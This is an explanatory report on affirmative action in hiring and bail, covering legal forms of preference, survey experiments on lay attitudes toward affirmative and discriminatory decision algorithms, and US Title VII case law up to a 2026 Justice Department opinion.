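# Affirmative action in hiring and bail across countries: law, public opinion and automated decisions

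## What affirmative action means in hiring, in bail and in a computer program

Affirmative action is any measure that takes group membership into account in order to help a disadvantaged group. European Union lawyers call it positive action, Indians call it reservation and Canadians call it employment equity. Governments, employers and universities use it to help people who have been excluded because of their race, caste, ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Supporters regard it as a remedy for discrimination, while opponents regard it as further discrimination against different people.

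The dispute now extends to computer programs. Employers use software to score job applicants, and some courts use it to estimate whether an accused person will offend again. Designers can make such a program favour members of groups that have suffered discrimination, which makes it an affirmative algorithm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked US residents to judge such programs and warned that the results might not hold in countries with different laws and attitudes. Any comparison between countries has to specify which policy people are judging, because "affirmative action" covers both advertising a job in a minority newspaper and reserving a fixed share of posts.

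### From outreach to quotas

The European Commission's *International perspectives on positive action measures* (2009), a study of the European Union, Canada, the United States and South Africa, defines positive action as proportionate measures that aim at "full and effective equality in practice" for members of disadvantaged groups. The measures must be proportionate because jobs and houses are limited, and giving one group more of them leaves fewer for everyone else. The study accepts that loss only while the group's disadvantage lasts, and allows stronger measures where the disadvantage is more severe. It also allows long-term schemes, because some exclusion is too entrenched for a short one to correct.

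Outreach is the mildest form of affirmative action. The employer trains members of a disadvantaged group, or advertises jobs where they will see the notices, and then selects as before. Under a tie-break, the employer prefers the member of the disadvantaged group only when candidates are otherwise equal. A score bonus adds points to the scores of group members; a lower cut-off for them has the same effect. A numerical target is a share of places that the employer aims to fill from the group, but may miss if it can give a good reason. A quota is a fixed share of places that must go to the group.

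The order is rough, because a large bonus can reallocate more places than a small quota, and a target differs from a quota mainly in what happens to an employer who falls short. In *hyperFA\*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) separate "soft" measures such as training, which change the outcome indirectly, from "hard" ones such as quotas, which dictate it. Tie-breaks and bonuses fit neither label well. Some writers also use the term "affirmative action" more broadly. A list by the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden, which the European Commission study repeats, includes simply removing discrimination and redefining "merit", both of which an employer can do without considering anyone's group.

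An invented example shows how much depends on the form of affirmative action. An employer has 20 interviews to offer and 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from the disadvantaged group B. Fourteen A applicants and two B applicants score above 80 points and take 16 of the places. Of the 14 A applicants, two have 81 points and the rest have more. Four applicants from each group have exactly 80 and tie for the last four places. Two more B applicants have 77, and the remaining B applicants have less.

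If the employer draws lots among the eight who tie, it will interview 16 A applicants and 4 B applicants on average. With a tie-break, all four last places go to group B, and nobody loses an interview to a person with a lower score. But a bonus of 5 points lifts the two B applicants with 77 points to 82, past the two A applicants with 81, who lose their interviews. Under a quota of half, the employer has to go further down the B list and turn away two more A applicants, each with at least 82 points.

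| Rule (invented example) | A interviews | B interviews | Share of A applicants | Share of B applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery among the tied | 16 (average) | 4 (average) | 27% | 10% |
| Tie-break | 14 | 6 | 23% | 15% |
| Bonus of 5 points | 12 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Quota of half | 10 | 10 | 17% | 25% |

With the bonus, one in five applicants from each group happens to get an interview. Computer scientists call equal selection rates demographic parity, and use it as a measure of fairness. The quota instead selects equal numbers from each group, which gives members of group B, the smaller group, one and a half times the others' chance of an interview. Equal rates and equal numbers coincide only when the groups are the same size, so a person who tells a pollster that outcomes for groups should be "equal" could mean either.

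A numerical target does not by itself determine who is selected. If this employer aims to interview eight people from group B but uses group membership only to break ties, it will fall two short and must explain why. Different rules can also produce the same list of names. Here, a quota of eight places for group B would select the same twenty people as the 5-point bonus. With the next batch of applicants, the bonus would still be 5 points, but the number of people selected from group B could change. The quota would still give group B eight places, however large or small an advantage that required.

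### Direct and indirect discrimination

Most of the legal trouble arises because an employer can discriminate in two ways, and avoiding one can lead to the other. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) give the example of an employer who bases each new employee's salary on their last one. In an industry that underpays women, this rule perpetuates the pay gap even though it doesn't mention sex.

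The nearest American terms for direct and indirect discrimination are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", but they match only loosely. According to Lima and colleagues, disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, whereas European lawyers look at the grounds of the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a well-known American test for disparate impact, the four-fifths rule, under which the protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the invented example, group B's rate is 38 percent of group A's under the lottery and 64 percent under the tie-break. It reaches 80 percent only with the bonus. The quota of half reverses the imbalance, and group A's rate is two thirds of group B's.

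A low ratio does not necessarily make the test unlawful, since the employer may be able to justify it. But the employer is open to complaints with or without the bonus. B applicants can complain of a neutral rule that shuts them out if the employer does nothing. If it adds the bonus, the two A applicants with 81 points can complain that they lost to people with 77 because they belong to group A.

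The two complaints rest on different ideas of equality. Formal equality requires a decision-maker to treat individuals alike. Substantive equality requires attention to people's starting positions, because treating people in unequal positions identically leaves the inequality in place. Weerts and colleagues describe the European ban on direct discrimination as serving formal equality, and the ban on indirect discrimination as partly serving substantive equality. Positive action goes further towards substantive equality, but it needs special permission because it departs from equal treatment. American scholars draw a similar contrast between anticlassification, the principle that government may not classify people by race at all, and antisubordination, the principle that law should end the inferior status of oppressed groups.

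Someone who believes in formal equality can accept outreach easily and a tie-break with some reluctance, but will find the bonus hard to accept. Someone who believes in substantive equality will ask why group B scores lower. If the reason is worse schooling, the scores may be accurate and still result from injustice, and people who agree on all the facts will disagree about whether it is an employer's job to repair it.

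### Bail: no fixed number of places, and other people at risk

Bail is the release of an accused person before trial, with or without conditions. A court, often a single judge or magistrate, decides whether to grant it. The conditions usually include a promise to return to court and may include a money deposit. A defendant who does not get bail goes into pretrial detention, also called remand. Because no court has yet found the defendant guilty, the decision rests largely on a forecast of whether the defendant will return for trial and whether anyone will come to harm in the meantime.

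A risk score expresses that forecast as a number, the estimated likelihood that police will arrest the defendant again or that the defendant will miss court. The program that Lima and colleagues described to their participants had learned from past bail decisions. It used the current charges and the criminal record to rate the risk of a new offence within two years, and then recommended whom to release. Because a score places all defendants on one scale, a court or a legislature can set a cut-off. The score also makes it easier to specify a preference for one group, because a different cut-off for that group is easier to see and measure than a judge's leniency.

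The score bonus carries over from hiring to bail, where it means taking points off the risk scores of one group or giving that group a more generous cut-off. Tie-breaks and quotas do not carry over, because a court has no fixed number of places to fill. When two defendants have the same score, the court can release both, so it does not need a tie-break. A quota would oblige it to free or hold people to make up a number.

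Lima and colleagues call bail "non-competitive" because releasing a defendant from group B does not send a defendant from group A to jail. Bail therefore does not raise the complaint, central to arguments about hiring, that one applicant was displaced by another. But a defendant from group A can still complain of unequal treatment if the court detains them at a score that would have freed a defendant from group B.

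Mistakes also harm different people in hiring and in bail. A wrong hiring decision hurts a good candidate who got no interview, or a company that hired badly. If a court releases someone who then commits a crime, the victim may have had no part in the case. If it detains someone who would have harmed no one, that defendant sits in a cell for months. A person can therefore support preference in hiring and reject it in bail, or the reverse, without contradiction, and an opinion about one is weak evidence of an opinion about the other.

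### What an affirmative algorithm does

A programmer can build any of the stronger forms into hiring software. The crudest method is to give group membership a positive weight in the formula, which Weerts and colleagues compare to a mechanical thumb on the score. Setting a separate cut-off score for each group has the same effect. A third method is to have the program find the best list of candidates that selects each group at the same rate. When one group's scores tend to be lower, the program can do this only by treating people with similar scores differently, which is why Weerts and colleagues speak of hidden quotas.

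Even a tie-break works differently in a computer program, because exact ties are rare when software scores people to several decimal places. If a woman scores 0.90 and a man scores 0.92, the difference may be noise. Weerts and colleagues consider a rule that treats scores within, for example, 0.05 of each other as equal and then prefers the under-represented group. The width of that band is a policy choice, though it looks like a technical one. In the invented example, a band of four points would put the B applicants with 77 ahead of the A applicants with 81, and the tie-break would select the same twenty people as the 5-point bonus.

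Cartier van Dissel and colleagues compare a ranked list with a blind draw. If group membership made no difference, the top 20 should resemble a blind draw from the 100 applicants, which would include eight from group B on average. Their program calculates the probability that a blind draw would be at least as lopsided as the real list, and reorders the list only if that probability is below a set limit, which is 10 percent in their examples. If the method were applied once to the invented applicants, at the twentieth place, it would reject a list with four B applicants, because a blind draw yields four or fewer only about 3 times in 100. It would accept the tie-break's list, which has six, because a blind draw yields six or fewer about 22 times in 100.

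That test aims at equal selection rates. To favour a group beyond its share of the applicants, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give its members extra weight in the draw. If the group makes up a share *p* of the pool, and the designer wants it to have a probability *ρ* of taking the first place, the weight is

*ω* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With 40 B applicants in 100 and a target of one half, *ω* is 1.5, so at the first draw each B applicant is one and a half times as likely to be picked as each A applicant. Further down the list, the B applicants' share drifts back towards 40 percent because they leave the pool faster. A strict quota would hold their share at half until they ran out, leaving only A applicants at the bottom of the ranking.

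In bail, an affirmative algorithm would lower the risk scores of groups that police have watched more closely than others, or give those groups a separate cut-off. This may not be preference, because the score predicts arrests, which are a flawed measure of crime. Police arrest some people who have committed no offence, and many offences lead to no arrest. If officers patrol group B's streets more heavily, two people who behave identically will build up different records, and the program will overstate the risk of the one from group B. Lowering that person's score then makes it more accurate. Weerts and colleagues argue that such a correction prevents discrimination and should not count as positive action. They say the same of correcting hiring software trained on the decisions of recruiters who underrated women.

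The argument is sound, but it requires evidence from outside the program. The arrest data don't show how much of the gap between two groups comes from policing and how much from real differences in offending, which may themselves result from past injustice. A designer who forces the rates to be equal assumes that the whole gap is measurement error. If only half of it is, the other half of the adjustment is affirmative action.

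Descriptions for the public tend to omit these details. Lima and colleagues told some participants that, among people with "similar" qualifications or criminal records, the program was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups. A reader could take that to mean a tie-break or a sizeable bonus.

### How common affirmative action is

The widest count comes from a dataset begun at UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics in Helsinki. Gisselquist, Schotte and Kim (2023) found affirmative action in 45 of the 53 countries they covered in *Affirmative action around the world*. Gisselquist, Kim and colleagues (2025) updated the dataset under the same title and found it in 60 of 81 countries. At least two coders worked on each country, using laws, scholarship and press reports. They counted a policy if it rested on the constitution or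 national law, was in force at some point between 2000 and 2021, and served a group that the state recognises by race, ethnicity, language, religion, caste or culture.

The researchers began with the countries where they most expected to find a policy, so 60 out of 81 is not a world rate. Their definition also excludes measures for women alone and measures for disabled people. The 2023 version therefore lists Germany as having no affirmative action, although the European Commission study describes job quotas for disabled people as an intrinsic part of German employment policy. The 2023 version also lists the United Kingdom as having none, although an Act of 2000 required Northern Ireland's police to recruit one Catholic for each non-Catholic. Some classifications have since changed. The 2023 version had two Northern European countries without a policy, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and the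 2025 version has only one.

| Field (2025 version) | Countries with a policy, of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Political representation | 37 |
| Education | 36 |
| Public employment | 33 |
| Private employment | 23 |
| Other, such as housing and land | 28 |

Affirmative action policies in public employment are split almost evenly between quotas and softer preferences, such as favouring the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified. Gisselquist and colleagues found quotas for private employers in only four countries: Australia, Malaysia, Taiwan and Burundi. Taiwan requires firms bidding for public contracts to have at least 1 percent Indigenous employees. The beneficiaries of affirmative action include people of African descent in Brazil and Uruguay and Roma in Hungary and Serbia, but they are not always minorities. Malaysia's policies favour ethnic Malays, the country's largest group,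 who held political power when the policies began but lagged economically.

The dataset has no category for criminal justice, and its examples under "other" concern housing, land and natural resources. People in dozens of countries can judge an affirmative hiring algorithm against some national practice of ethnic preference, but the dataset records no comparable practice for bail.

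## An experiment with US residents on algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

Lima and colleagues ran one experiment on hiring and one on bail. They chose hiring because applicants compete for places, and added bail, where defendants do not compete, because few people would think of affirmative action there. They recruited 1,200 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Excluding seven who failed an attention check or could not say afterwards what kind of decision they had read about left 598 people in the hiring experiment and 595 in the bail experiment.

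### What the participants read

Everyone in the hiring experiment read about a program that had learned from several companies' past decisions. It scored applicants on their résumés and cover letters, then recommended whom to interview. Everyone in the bail experiment read about the risk-scoring program described earlier. A quarter of the participants read nothing more about their program and served as a comparison group.

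The rest read one further paragraph. In the affirmative version, the program favoured the historically marginalised among people with similar qualifications or criminal records. In the discriminatory version, it favoured the historically privileged in the same way. In the equal-treatment version, it was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. (Lima and colleagues call this the "fair" algorithm, which rather prejudges the matter.)

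None of the paragraphs named a group or contained the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". Each used the phrase "was found to be" to describe the algorithm's behaviour, which may have made readers view the affirmative program less favourably. Affirmative action is normally a policy that somebody adopts and defends, but here a program trained on past decisions turned out to favour the marginalised, and a reader could take that for a malfunction.

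The team also varied what participants did first. A third went straight to the program. Another third first rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are in their country. The remaining third read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had long applied different criteria to marginalised and privileged groups, then gave the same ratings. With four programs and three introductions, each experiment had twelve groups of about fifty people.

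Participants rated the program on four measures. They answered one question each on fairness and trust, from 0 to 6, and one on support, from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). For objectivity, they rated their agreement, also from −3 to 3, with four statements, such as that the recommendations "are rational and objective". On every measure, a difference of one point is therefore one step on a seven-point scale.

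### Equal treatment came first in both settings

The table gives the main results. *F* compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within each group, and would be near 1 if the groups differed only by chance. Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in answers associated with the type of program, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The last two columns show differences between average ratings, in points.

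| Setting and measure | *F* | Partial η² | Equal-treatment minus affirmative | Affirmative minus discriminatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring: fairness | 45.63 | 0.19 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Hiring: trust | 32.23 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Hiring: objectivity | 45.80 | 0.19 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| Hiring: support | 38.65 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Bail: fairness | 61.41 | 0.24 | 1.99 | 0.25 (not significant) |
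| Bail: trust | 37.53 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Bail: objectivity | 42.87 | 0.18 | 1.56 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Bail: support | 48.35 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.37 (not significant) |

All eight *F* values are significant at *p* < .001, so chance alone would produce values this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Participants rated the equal-treatment program above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on every measure. They also thought it fairer than the program they knew nothing about, by 0.67 points in hiring and 1.14 in bail, so apparently people do not assume equal treatment when nobody mentions it.

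The affirmative program did better in hiring than in bail. In hiring, it scored about a point higher than the discriminatory program on each measure, and people trusted and supported it about as much as the comparison program, which they knew nothing about. In bail, it scored below the comparison program on all four measures and about level with the discriminatory one. Chance would not readily explain the difference between the two settings. On fairness, the affirmative program's lead over the discriminatory one was 0.65 points larger in hiring, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference.

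People minded preference more in bail than in hiring, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they objected mainly because it takes places from others. Lima and colleagues suggest that liberals may accept priority as a way of sharing out scarce places, but regard reoffending as an individual's own choice. They also point out that a mistaken release can harm a stranger. Their questionnaire had no questions that could separate these explanations. The kind of decision matters in other ways too. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked about loans and took their results as support for the principle of affirmative action.

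### Politics in hiring, race in bail

Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from conservative (−2) to liberal (2). In hiring, the effect of politics on ratings depended on the program (for fairness, *F*(3,580) = 3.67, *p* = .01; for support, *F*(3,580) = 6.11, *p* < .001). The more liberal participants were, the worse they rated the discriminatory program on every measure, and the more they trusted and supported the affirmative one. Ratings of the equal-treatment program did not vary with politics. In bail, the same tests were not significant (for fairness, *F*(3,574) = 1.87, *p* = .13; for support, *F*(3,574) = 1.16, *p* = .33).

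Participants' race made no detectable difference to their ratings of the hiring programs (for fairness, *F*(3,590) = 0.51, *p* = .68), but it did for the bail programs (*F*(3,587) = 3.51, *p* = .02). Non-White participants rated the affirmative bail program 0.79 points fairer than White participants did, and their support for it was 0.94 points higher. The two groups did not differ reliably on any other bail program. Gender did not reliably change how people ranked the programs in either setting, although earlier research had found more support for affirmative action among women.

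White and non-White participants in the bail experiment gave similar ratings to the program they knew nothing about, and their ratings differed only when the program favoured the marginalised. This suggests that the racial gap did not reflect greater general support for computers in court among non-White participants. However, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of judicial decisions by AI more than the majority did.

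The experiments only partly support the conclusion that politics mattered in hiring and race mattered in bail. Lima and colleagues analysed the two experiments separately and did not test whether the political and racial divides differed between them. The political divide was wider in hiring, but that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the racial divide differed in trust and perceived objectivity. Non-White participants rated the affirmative program about one point higher than White participants did on both measures in bail, but there was almost no gap in hiring. For fairness and support, the difference between settings could be due to chance.

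The paper's abstract also overstates how much some people liked the affirmative program. It says that liberals and racial minorities rate affirmative systems "as positively as their fair counterparts", but the paper's tables contradict this. In hiring, the gap between the equal-treatment and affirmative programs did not vary reliably with politics on any measure. The fitted lines imply that the most liberal participants would still rate the affirmative program about 1.2 points less fair than the equal-treatment one, support it about 0.7 points less and trust it about half a point less. In bail, non-White participants rated the affirmative program about 1.4 points less fair than the equal-treatment one, compared with about 2.3 points for White participants.

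As the abstract says, the most conservative participants rated the affirmative hiring program about the same as the discriminatory one, and White participants did the same for bail. Participants therefore disagreed about whether favouring marginalised groups is as bad as favouring privileged ones. Liberals judging hiring and non-White participants judging bail thought it was clearly better, but they still rated a program that favoured nobody as fairer. These divisions were small. The interactions of program type with politics and race account for 2 or 3 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 14 to 24 percent for program type itself.

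### Information about past injustice

The introductions did not significantly change the average ratings in either experiment, although some scholars argue that people would judge algorithms differently if they considered the injustice around them. For fairness, the effect was *F*(2,586) = 0.50 (*p* = .61) in hiring and *F*(2,583) = 0.44 (*p* = .65) in bail. Nor did the introductions significantly help or hurt any particular program (*p* = .58 and *p* = .31). The hiring comparison has a flaw, because the team recruited the people who read about injustice a week after the others, whereas it recruited everyone at the same time for the bail experiment.

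Reading about past injustice changed how the bail participants saw the courts, but it did not make them more supportive of a program that favoured disadvantaged groups. Those who had read the text rated bail decisions in their country 0.56 points less fair than those who had not (*F*(1,400) = 12.39, *p* < .001), and they were more doubtful that courts treat different groups alike. The text had less effect in hiring, where it lowered only the rating of procedures, by 0.29 points.

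An average change of zero can hide shifts in opposite directions, as the same team had found in another hiring experiment. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment and was presented at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. All 716 participants, again US residents from Prolific, read about a program that gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. Half first read about the long history of discrimination against Black applicants. The team also varied whether the text explained that such programs learn from human decisions and may repeat human biases, but this explanation had little or no effect.

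Overall, the history did not change ratings of the biased program, but its effect differed between White participants and everyone else. On a scale from −3 to 3, White participants rated the fairness of the program's results at about −1.3 on average without the history and −1.6 with it, while the others averaged about −1.6 without it and −1.2 with it. Both groups still thought the program unfair, but the two changes differ by 0.66 points (*p* < .01). The history's effect also differed between the groups on ratings of fair procedure, respectful treatment and trust.

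Surprisingly, members of minorities thought better of a program biased against Black applicants after reading about bias against Black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that the text drew attention to prejudiced people, so the program looked better by comparison. White participants may have needed the reminder that discrimination is common, whereas others would have thought of it anyway. They do not seem to have learned anything new from the text, because their stated belief in racial injustice did not rise. The experiment did not test either suggestion directly.

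The two-domain study may contain a similar split. Its models test for interactions between the program and the introduction, and between the program and race, but not among all three. Such a test would have had little chance of finding anything, because each of the twelve groups had only about fifty people, some seventeen of them non-White. The study therefore shows only that information about injustice did not change opinion on average. The CHI experiment cannot answer the question either, because it had no affirmative program. It shows that the history can change people's tolerance of a program that harms a disadvantaged group, but not whether it changes their willingness to favour that group.

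### Who counts as marginalised

Lima and colleagues explain the disagreements with a theory from Gray and Pratt's *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2025). According to the theory, people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template in which someone harms a vulnerable victim. People who share the template can still disagree if they see different people as the victim.

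Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to politics in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, which reports twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants (University at Buffalo, 2026). They found that liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. A liberal would then see an affirmative algorithm as help for people at special risk. A conservative who thinks all applicants are about equally vulnerable would see only that it treats some of them worse.

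Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups came to mind as historically marginalised in their country, and one researcher sorted the answers. Racial or ethnic groups appeared in 81.6 percent of answers, women or men in 23.1 percent, people on low incomes in 15.6 percent and LGBTQ+ people in 12.8 percent. No other group reached 10 percent. The setting influenced the answers. In the hiring experiment, 31 percent of participants named women or men, compared with 15 percent in the bail experiment. People on low incomes were named by 10 percent of participants in the hiring experiment and 21 percent in the bail experiment.

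Some of the results fit the theory. In both the hiring and bail experiments, each step towards the liberal end of the scale raised the odds of naming a racial group by more than half. White participants were less likely than others to name racial groups only in the bail experiment, which was also the only one where opinion about the affirmative program differed by race.

Other results fit this explanation badly. Participants' politics predicted whether they named racial groups as marginalised about as strongly in the bail experiment as in the hiring experiment, but did not reliably predict their opinion of the bail programs. In the hiring experiment, the odds of naming women or men as marginalised were about three times as high among women and non-binary participants as among men, but gender made no reliable difference to ratings of the affirmative program. Bail participants who read about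 injustice saw the courts as less fair but did not rate the affirmative program any higher. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a half-point shift in beliefs about the courts might change opinion of the program by too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

Lima and colleagues show that liberals name more groups and rate the affirmative hiring program more favourably, but they do not report whether the individuals who named more groups also rated it higher. Even such a link would only be a correlation, and naming a group is a crude measure of belief. Someone can know which groups others call "historically marginalised" without thinking that those groups are still at a disadvantage. The coding also put mentions of men and women in the same category.

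The CHI experiment comes closer to connecting belief and judgement in the same person. Participants who believed more strongly in racial injustice rated the biased program as less fair, and differences in belief accounted for part of the gap between White participants' ratings and those of other participants. That evidence is also correlational, and it concerns only a program that discriminates against Black applicants. Womick and colleagues support the general theory with experimental evidence that changing people's assumptions about who is vulnerable changes their moral judgements. None of these studies ran an equivalent experiment on judgements of an affirmative algorithm.

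The main rival is moral foundations theory. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* summarises it as the view that liberals give more weight than conservatives to harm and fairness, while conservatives give more to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) found that only some of these differences persist when the questions specify a liberal, moderate or conservative group. They concluded that liberals and conservatives differ both in their moral concerns and in which groups they side with.

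A simpler explanation requires neither theory. A person who believes in formal equality can agree that Black applicants have suffered severe discrimination and still object to any program that scores people by group. Both that person and someone who denies the discrimination would give the affirmative program a low rating, so the experiments cannot distinguish them. Lima and colleagues left the groups unnamed to find out which ones people would think of and to avoid defensive reactions, but this makes the problem worse, because two participants who disagreed may have been picturing different beneficiaries. Earlier research they cite found affirmative action more acceptable for disabled people than for some other groups. A better test would name the group and ask each participant both how disadvantaged it is and whether the program should favour it.

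### Who took part

Two thirds of the participants were White, 14 percent were Black, 9 percent Asian and 4 percent multiracial. Their average age was 39, and they leaned slightly liberal, at 0.43 on the scale from −2 to 2. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed towards White and liberal people. In hiring, participants rated the affirmative program fairer than the discriminatory one, and the gap grew by about 0.42 points with each step towards the liberal end of the scale, so in a politically balanced sample it would have been closer to 0.7 points than 0.9. The bail participants were also about three years older than the hiring participants and slightly more conservative, which may explain a little of the difference between the settings.

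In analysing race, the team grouped everyone who did not identify as White as "non-White". This gave the tests more statistical power but combined people with very different experiences of employers, police and courts. No more than about twenty Black participants could have rated the affirmative bail program. The team also compared racial groups in more detail, though most of those tests were not significant or only borderline. Asian participants' views of the affirmative program were closer to those of Black participants than to those of White participants, and Black participants were more critical than others of the discriminatory hiring program.

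The participants were also observers, with nothing to gain or lose from the program. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites evidence that people react differently when a decision is about them. A rejected applicant or a detained defendant might rank the programs differently. Some participants may also have given answers they thought respectable, especially about a program that favoured the privileged.

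All the participants lived in the United States, so Lima and colleagues warn that the results might not hold elsewhere. They think the affirmative program would probably be illegal under US law, though European Union law might allow something similar. The theory they rely on has a similar limit. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier version of the work on vulnerability by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, reported that all its participants were in the United States and that it was "unknown" how far the findings apply to other cultures.

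## Hiring law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects White applicants as well as Black ones and men as well as women, and it has no general exception for affirmative action. Employers have still run affirmative action plans under it for half a century, because the Supreme Court allowed one in 1979 and another in 1987. Both decisions still stand. Since 2025 the federal agencies that enforce the statute have opposed such plans, but an agency's opinion does not have the force of a court ruling.

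### The plans that the Supreme Court allowed

In 1974 Kaiser Aluminum and the steelworkers' union agreed to reserve for Black workers half the places in a training programme for skilled craft jobs. At Kaiser's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, fewer than 2 percent of the craft workers were Black, compared with 39 percent of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a White worker, sued because the company had rejected him for the programme and accepted Black workers with less seniority.

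The Supreme Court sided with the company in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Title VII says that it does not require employers to prefer a group to correct a statistical imbalance. The Court noted that Congress had not written "require or permit", suggesting that some voluntary preferences were allowed. It approved Kaiser's plan because the plan opened jobs that had traditionally excluded Black workers and placed an acceptable burden on White workers, since nobody lost a job and half the trainees were White. The plan was also temporary and would end once the share of Black craft workers matched the local workforce. Kaiser did not have to prove or admit that it had itself discriminated.

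Santa Clara County in California had no women among its 238 skilled craft workers when it promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher. Joyce had scored 73 in an interview, and Paul Johnson, who wanted the same post, had scored 75. The Court upheld the promotion in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The county's plan reserved no posts for women and treated sex as one consideration among several, and Johnson kept his job and could apply again. (The Constitution binds a county as well, but Johnson had sued only under Title VII.)

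### Disparate impact and the ban on adjusting scores

Title VII also covers indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The Court held that they were unlawful even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

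Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The same Act banned the easiest way for an employer to avoid such a claim, which was to adjust test scores by race. In the 1980s, public employment offices had ranked people who took a federal aptitude test only against members of their own racial group, so a Black applicant and a White applicant could receive the same percentile rank for different raw scores. Critics called this "race norming". Under the Act, employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter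 the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can still change a test that screens out too many Black applicants.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 did not change the law on other affirmative action that was "in accordance with the law", so *Weber* and *Johnson* survived. But the Act also made it unlawful for race to be even one of several motivating factors in an employment decision. Opponents of preference now often quote this provision.

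### Ricci, Harvard and Ames

The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide whom to promote, and White firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. An employer may discard results for this reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and a statistical gap alone is not enough. In a passage that is important for software, the Court added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before anyone takes a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

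The 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court applied the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments but not private employers, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds institutions that receive federal money. It did not rule on Title VII. According to HR Dive (2026), lawyers said at the time that the ruling covered higher education but might have a chilling effect in the workplace.

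The ruling matters to private employers mainly as a sign of how the justices may read Title VII. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Titles VI and VII use similar language, and he read Title VI as forbidding anyone to treat a person worse even partly because of race. The Court's rejection of racial diversity as a justification changed little for employers, because the Supreme Court had never accepted that justification under Title VII.

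In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), all nine justices agreed that a plaintiff from a majority group needs no more evidence than anyone else. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had favoured gay colleagues, and the lower courts had required extra evidence from her. The decision removed a requirement that White and male plaintiffs had faced in some parts of the country. The justices did not reconsider voluntary affirmative action plans.

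### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14173, which revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action on race and, later, sex. Contractors must still take affirmative action for disabled people and protected veterans, because statutes impose those duties. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

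The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact law was constitutional as the commission applied it. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not. The office argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects groups unequally, so employers liable for unequal results will be tempted to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven's discarded exam. The office reasons that since the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure employers to do so either.

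The office reinterpreted disparate-impact law as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination, and tightened each of the steps Congress had laid down. It did not conclude that the law had to be abandoned.

| Step in the 1991 Act | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant shows that a practice causes a disparate impact | The practice itself must cause it, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices |
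| The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | The practice need only serve a valid business purpose rationally; aptitude tests, diplomas and background checks are presumed job-related |
| The applicant shows that the employer refused a less harmful alternative | The alternative must work equally well, including on cost; a debatable case fails |

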